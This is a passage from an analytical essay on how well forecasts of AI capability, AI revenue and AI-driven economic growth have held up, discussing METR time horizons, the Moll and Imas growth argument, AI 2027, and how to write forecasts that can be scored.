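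The two models treat planning differently. The AI Futures model gives research taste its own rate of improvement, so coding can be fully automated while judgement is still poor. METR's model has no separate measure of taste and treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding already involves. In effect, it assumes that AI will take over choosing experiments along the same curve as writing code. Agents completed all the engineering for two research projects, but experts rejected both papers, which suggests that this assumption is optimistic.

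Research taste is also narrower than strategic planning. Choosing experiments on a limited budget resembles strategic planning, but neither model covers how rivals respond or whether to enter a market.

### Could growth reach double digits?

Some people at AI companies expect these feedbacks to produce economic growth of 10 per cent a year or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call this extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. They still expect the explosion in AI's capabilities to continue.

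One recommended method is to start with the level of income. A country whose income doubles in 15 years has grown by an average of 4.7 per cent a year, and one whose income rises tenfold has grown by 16.6 per cent. A forecaster who would hesitate to predict a tenfold rise in income in 15 years should also hesitate to predict annual growth of 16.6 per cent over that period.

Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion. Normally, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are only so many people to work with it. If machines could do all the work, output would grow in proportion to capital:

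growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

If an economy invested 30 per cent of its output, produced 50 cents a year from each dollar of capital, and lost 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year, it would grow by 10 per cent a year (0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05) without any new inventions.

They argue that five things must all be true for this to happen soon. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what has been automated, instead of on things like personal services or land. Somebody must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. AI must also automate research and make technology improve explosively.

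Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions makes the argument look stronger than it is. If each had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 per cent of the time. But they are not independent, since automated research would also speed up automation elsewhere. The fifth may not be necessary, because the formula above gives 10 per cent growth with no improvement in technology. The argument depends mostly on the first two conditions.

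If automated work can't replace any of the remaining human work, that remaining work limits output, as in Amdahl's law. Even if all displaced workers move to the remaining work, automating half of the economy's work can at most double output, which is growth of 4.7 per cent a year over 15 years. Raising output tenfold requires automating 90 per cent of the work.

In economics, weak links are the tasks that hold everything else back. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, centres on them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes its results, in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

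Demand could be another limit. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. Consumers would then buy a smaller share, which could reduce the returns to AI innovation. The Bennett School of Public Policy objects more generally that most forecasts estimate how much more people will produce with AI, and few cover what people will want it for.

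*weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the most serious reply to Jones's work. It argues that weak links matter only while they depend on human labour, so once robots can do the remaining physical tasks, it no longer matters how much those tasks limit the rest. It also points out that Jones's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. In those data, about 2 per cent of tasks a year move from people to machines. If that means 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks, 26 per cent of today's human tasks would be automated in 15 years. Automating 90 per cent in the same period would take about 14 per cent a year, or seven times the historical rate.

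Rapid growth may not require full automation either. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes Epoch AI's GATE model, which combines AI progress, investment and automation across the economy. In the model, growth rises sharply well before machines can do everything, because investors who expect large returns build much more computing power than they do today. Potlogea and Ho nevertheless consider the model's early results implausibly aggressive.

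This reply makes Moll and Imas look overconfident, but it doesn't make double-digit growth likely by the late 2030s. Someone would still have to build the robots, power stations and factories, and get permission for them. Progress in coding is poor evidence of how fast that can happen.

Moll has bet money on the forecast. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and an ally pay $240,000 if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person has risen within a year to at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. Otherwise the philosopher William MacAskill and two others pay $60,000. At these stakes, each side expects to gain if MacAskill's side thinks the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent and Moll's side thinks it is below. The bet tests only part of the argument, because if growth peaked at 12 per cent a year, Moll would win even though the result contradicted Moll and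 Imas's forecast.

Strategic planning could be one of the last weak links. If it made up 5 per cent of all work and AI did everything else, output could rise up to 20-fold, enough for two decades of double-digit growth. But that would require nearly everyone whose job was automated to become a competent planner. If few of them could, the shortage of good plans would limit growth much sooner.

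## How have the forecasts fared?

Moll's bet with MacAskill may not be settled until 2033, but many forecasts of coding ability and AI revenue can already be scored, and most of these were too low. Most productivity forecasts run to 2030 or later, so there is much less to score.

### One forecast and two tests

On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Cotra gave a 20 per cent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance that it would be above about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra predicted a higher figure because progress seemed to have sped up.

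By 5 March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with ten months still to go. Agents had also written a web browser and ported a large game to a new system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Compared with that figure, the January forecast was almost exactly right and the March forecast was nearly four times too high.

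But METR had since moved to harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising tenfold in a year. At that rate, extrapolating back from 27 hours gives a horizon of about 2.7 hours on the new tasks for a leading model in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January suite. If the new tasks halve every model's horizon, 27 hours on them corresponds to about 54 hours on the suite that Cotra was forecasting. That is above Cotra's range and closer, in doublings, to 100 hours than to 24.

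This conversion is rough, because Opus 4.5 may have been ahead of the trend and the ratio may differ for longer tasks. But it shows that the change of test is enough to reverse which forecast looks better. The two forecasts would be equally accurate at a result of 49 hours on the old suite.

The smaller change in January raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 per cent, from two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite to about three and a half hours on the new one. It would also have turned a losing bet that GPT-5 would pass three hours into a winning one. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random noise.

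*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing power. METR's November estimate is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not shown up yet, but the forecast runs through 2027.

### Checking the trend line against later models

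*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) tested whether the horizon trend would have predicted recent models. The paper fitted a line to leading models released before February 2025, when the first coding agents arrived, and compared it with the eight leading models that METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted. METR first estimated that horizons double every seven months, and at that rate a factor of 3.6 is about 13 months of progress.

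Eight misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem. Each model builds on earlier ones, so a single acceleration in 2025 would have put all eight above the line. The researchers also chose the cut-off in 2026, when people already knew that progress had sped up. Malo and colleagues add that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result. The backtest shows that a forecaster who trusted the old line in early 2025 would have underestimated progress, but it can't show that today's steeper line will continue.

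They also extrapolated two trend lines. The line fitted to models since 2023, which doubles every 129 days, reaches a 40-hour working week around December 2026. The line fitted to models since 2019 reaches it in November 2027. At the faster rate, going from METR's measurement of 27 hours to 40 hours would take about ten weeks, so it would take a year only if progress slowed sharply. The faster line reaches a working month of 167 hours in September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. That range is too narrow because it reflects only which models were in the sample and leaves out uncertainty about the tasks.

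### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents take over AI research within a few years. Commenters on the forum LessWrong checked its near-term figures that August in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85 per cent by the end of that month, but the actual record was about 75 per cent. Six months later the record was still only 80.9 per cent, close to the limit set by the benchmark's flawed tasks.

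Another commenter noted that the scenario's fastest curve reached an 80 per cent time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. The longest such horizon that Malo and colleagues list is 3.1 hours, for a model from April 2026, so this prediction was also too fast.

On other measures the scenario was too slow. In it, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). METR found that the rate of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which Mowshowitz considers several months ahead of the scenario. But METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could also be behind the scenario.

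Todd cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project that events overall have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely path, but their median dates were later, so they roughly expected events to run slightly behind it.

### Who was too slow?

Todd, a writer on AI, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Todd, who scored the panel's forecasts, joined it himself in August 2025.

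| Question | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's on average | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |
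| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | See below | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. If the solution is confirmed, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1.

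Todd names two causes for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread the early scores on hard tests. Steady growth in ability can raise a score from 2 to 4 per cent in one period and from 10 to 20 per cent in another, but someone who expects another two-point gain will predict 12 per cent instead of 20.

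The timing of Todd's scoring makes forecasters look more prone to underestimating progress than they were. By October, a forecast for December could already have proved too low, because the outcome had passed it, but not too high. For example, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be much too optimistic, but it stays open until the year ends.

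The forecasts also differ greatly in form. Panel members gave numbers with dates, while company leaders mostly made statements in interviews and essays. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. The upper end of that range is three times as long as they expected, which many people would consider more than slightly too optimistic.

Selecting different forecasts changes the ranking. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent public claims. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true, the claim that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included claims that AI would write 90 per cent of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The ledger counts a claim that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd treats it as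 a reasonable forecast with a delay. Prominent claims are also probably bolder than the average forecast.

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 tournament questions that have come due. Participants underestimated AI progress on three standard benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. Anyone who relies on superforecasters' AI forecasts should therefore adjust them upwards, though the record covers only one period of fast progress, and the same adjustment would overshoot if progress stalled.

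### Good on benchmarks, poor on revenue

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who responded to a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The survey separates ability from revenue more cleanly because the same people answered questions about both.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
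|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were far more accurate about benchmarks than the groups in Todd's comparison. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and half of them expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so fast progress seemed plausible to them. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half.

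Part of the revenue error came from the survey's outdated baseline of $4.7 billion. It used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, but many of the respondents who explained their answers expected it to double or triple.

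Respondents overestimated scores on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the test may explain this better than poor forecasting does. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores had stopped near 80 per cent. It doubted that faulty questions were the reason, since it put the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent. OpenAI's later audit found a higher error rate, which suggests that faulty questions were the reason.

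Companies' own revenue forecasts can instead be too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below its earlier projections. In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed the superforecasters' figure five months early. To predict one company's revenue, a forecaster has to be right about its market share as well as demand.

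### Productivity forecasts that are still open

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Compounded over ten years, the lowest would make the economy less than 1 per cent larger, and the highest would make it almost 14 times as large. The table below shows when some of these estimates can be checked.

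| Forecast | Predicted effect | When it comes due |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Productivity growth almost 1.5 points a year higher for ten years after widespread adoption | No fixed date |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP at most about 0.7% higher in total | 2034 |
| International Monetary Fund, 2025 | European productivity about 1% higher | 2030 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | US productivity and GDP 1.5% higher | 2035 |
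| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | World output growing by 30% a year | 2035 |

Only one economic forecast in these sources has reached its target date. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and it has had none. They deserve little credit for this, because optimists and pessimists about the 2030s mostly agreed on it. Acemoglu's estimate implies a total gain of under 0.2 per cent by now, and Aghion and Bunel's higher estimate implies less than 2 per cent.

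Waiting until 2034 may not settle that dispute either. A forecaster can estimate how long it takes to tell two growth forecasts apart:

years needed ≈ (2 × yearly variation in growth / difference between the forecasts)²

Aghion and Bunel's task-based estimate is that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, 0.61 more than Acemoglu's. If growth typically varies by one point from year to year for other reasons, it would take about (2 × 1 / 0.61)² ≈ 11 years of data to tell the two estimates apart at two standard errors. The calculation also assumes that economists know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Nobody can observe that, so forecasts of AI's contribution can only be scored against another estimate. Forecasts of total growth avoid this problem, and extreme ones can be checked quickly because growth of 15 or 30 per cent would be obvious within a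 year.

### How far apart are economists and AI insiders?

Public statements suggest that people from AI labs expect much faster growth than most economists do. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year. Most economists on Cunningham's list expect AI to add less than 1.5 percentage points to growth.

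The extremes on that list overstate the disagreement, because some of them are not forecasts. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18 per cent a year by assuming that AI can do all work within 20 years. The 30 per cent figure is the output of the GATE model with its default settings, and the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

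Surveys find a much smaller gap. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) put the same questions to academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 2.0 per cent in standard medium-run forecasts. The typical AI company employee evidently expects much less growth than the best-known people in the industry do.

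*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, reports that economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks. Even then, they expected growth of only around 4 per cent a year. Amodei's figure is about three times that. To forecast double-digit growth, economists would have to change their minds about bottlenecks, investment and demand, as well as about how quickly AI will improve.

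Money and discussion may not close gaps like this. The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for arguments that persuaded others, but after four months neither the subject experts nor the superforecasters had persuaded the other group much. They were arguing about threats to humanity's survival, and growth might be easier to agree on because official figures come out every quarter. Moll and MacAskill's side agreed only on how to decide who was right. Their bet specifies a statistic, a threshold, a deadline and the stakes. Most of the public statements about explosive growth include none of these.

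### Writing a forecast that can be scored

Cunningham (2025) called for more forecasts of AI's economic effects in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, written after an AI conference in October 2025. More forecasts will help only if people can score them. Lee asks anyone who predicts AI's effect on labour to state the outcome, the level at which it applies (such as a task, a firm or a whole country) and the time span. Instead of "AI will transform programming", which has none of these, a forecaster could write "Employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 will be at least 10 per cent lower in June 2028 than in June 2026, according to ADP's payroll records".

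Small changes in the outcome being forecast can change the answer more than anything else in the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, compares two questions from one survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap may reflect the time needed to adopt the technology, but Sarma and colleagues note that wording can move answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

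A forecast also needs a probability, because a claim that something "could" happen is consistent with any outcome. In January Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. If it doesn't, Cotra's Brier score will be 0.01, and someone who said 1 per cent will score 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, and the difference is too small to be a reason to prefer the second forecaster. It would take dozens of similar forecasts to tell which forecaster is more accurate. If Cotra's probabilities are right, about one in ten of those forecasts should come true.

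A range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should contain the outcome 60 per cent of the time, so one hit or miss is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's ranges are well calibrated. Ten forecasts made in the same month about closely related benchmarks provide less evidence than ten independent forecasts, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress would affect them all. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

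Finally, the forecaster should say in advance what happens if the test changes. Cotra's January forecast could have included this rule:

- The outcome is the longest 50 per cent horizon that METR has published for a public model by 31 December 2026, on the January 2026 suite.
- If METR moves to new tasks, the scorer multiplies the new reading by the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon on the January suite to its horizon on the new tasks.
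- If METR doesn't publish both figures for Opus 4.5, the forecast is void.

Using several old models would give a better ratio than using one, because a single model may be unusually good at one set of tasks. The rule would still fail if the ratio changed with task length, but it would stop anyone from choosing the conversion after seeing the result.

### Does accuracy about coding tests carry over?

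The evidence so far suggests that predicting test scores and predicting economic effects are separate skills. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted most benchmark scores closely but greatly underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* overestimated SWE-bench scores and underestimated revenue. If a good forecast of test scores reliably led to a good forecast of revenue, the errors should at least have been in the same direction.

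Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. AI revenue grew faster than either group expected, which is evidence against the claim about usefulness. But this growth doesn't show that national productivity will soon rise, because customers can pay for AI well before they produce much more with it.

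A better test would check whether the people who were most accurate about coding scores in 2025 were also the most accurate about revenue that year, and later about productivity. In a related comparison, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their one-year forecasts as those who expected it later.

None of the dated forecasts above concerns strategic planning. In the closest one, most of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators wrongly predicted that the research agents would get stuck on errors, which is a matter of engineering rather than judgement. When METR reported in November that its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said this kind of result was no surprise, according to Newsroom America. Even if he had expected it for years, his comment can't be scored as a forecast because he made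 it after the result.

Forecasters could start with questions that can be settled soon. One forecaster might give a 40 per cent chance that, by the end of 2027, METR's staff will judge at least one in ten AI-designed tests useful, with the same reviewers judging the designs without being told which came from AI. Another might ask whether a public model will average more than the best script's $15.8 million over ten runs of the simulated software company, in worlds the model's developer has never seen. If real firms adopted AI-written plans in 2027, a forecast about which plans would still be profitable after two years could be checked in 2029 at the earliest.
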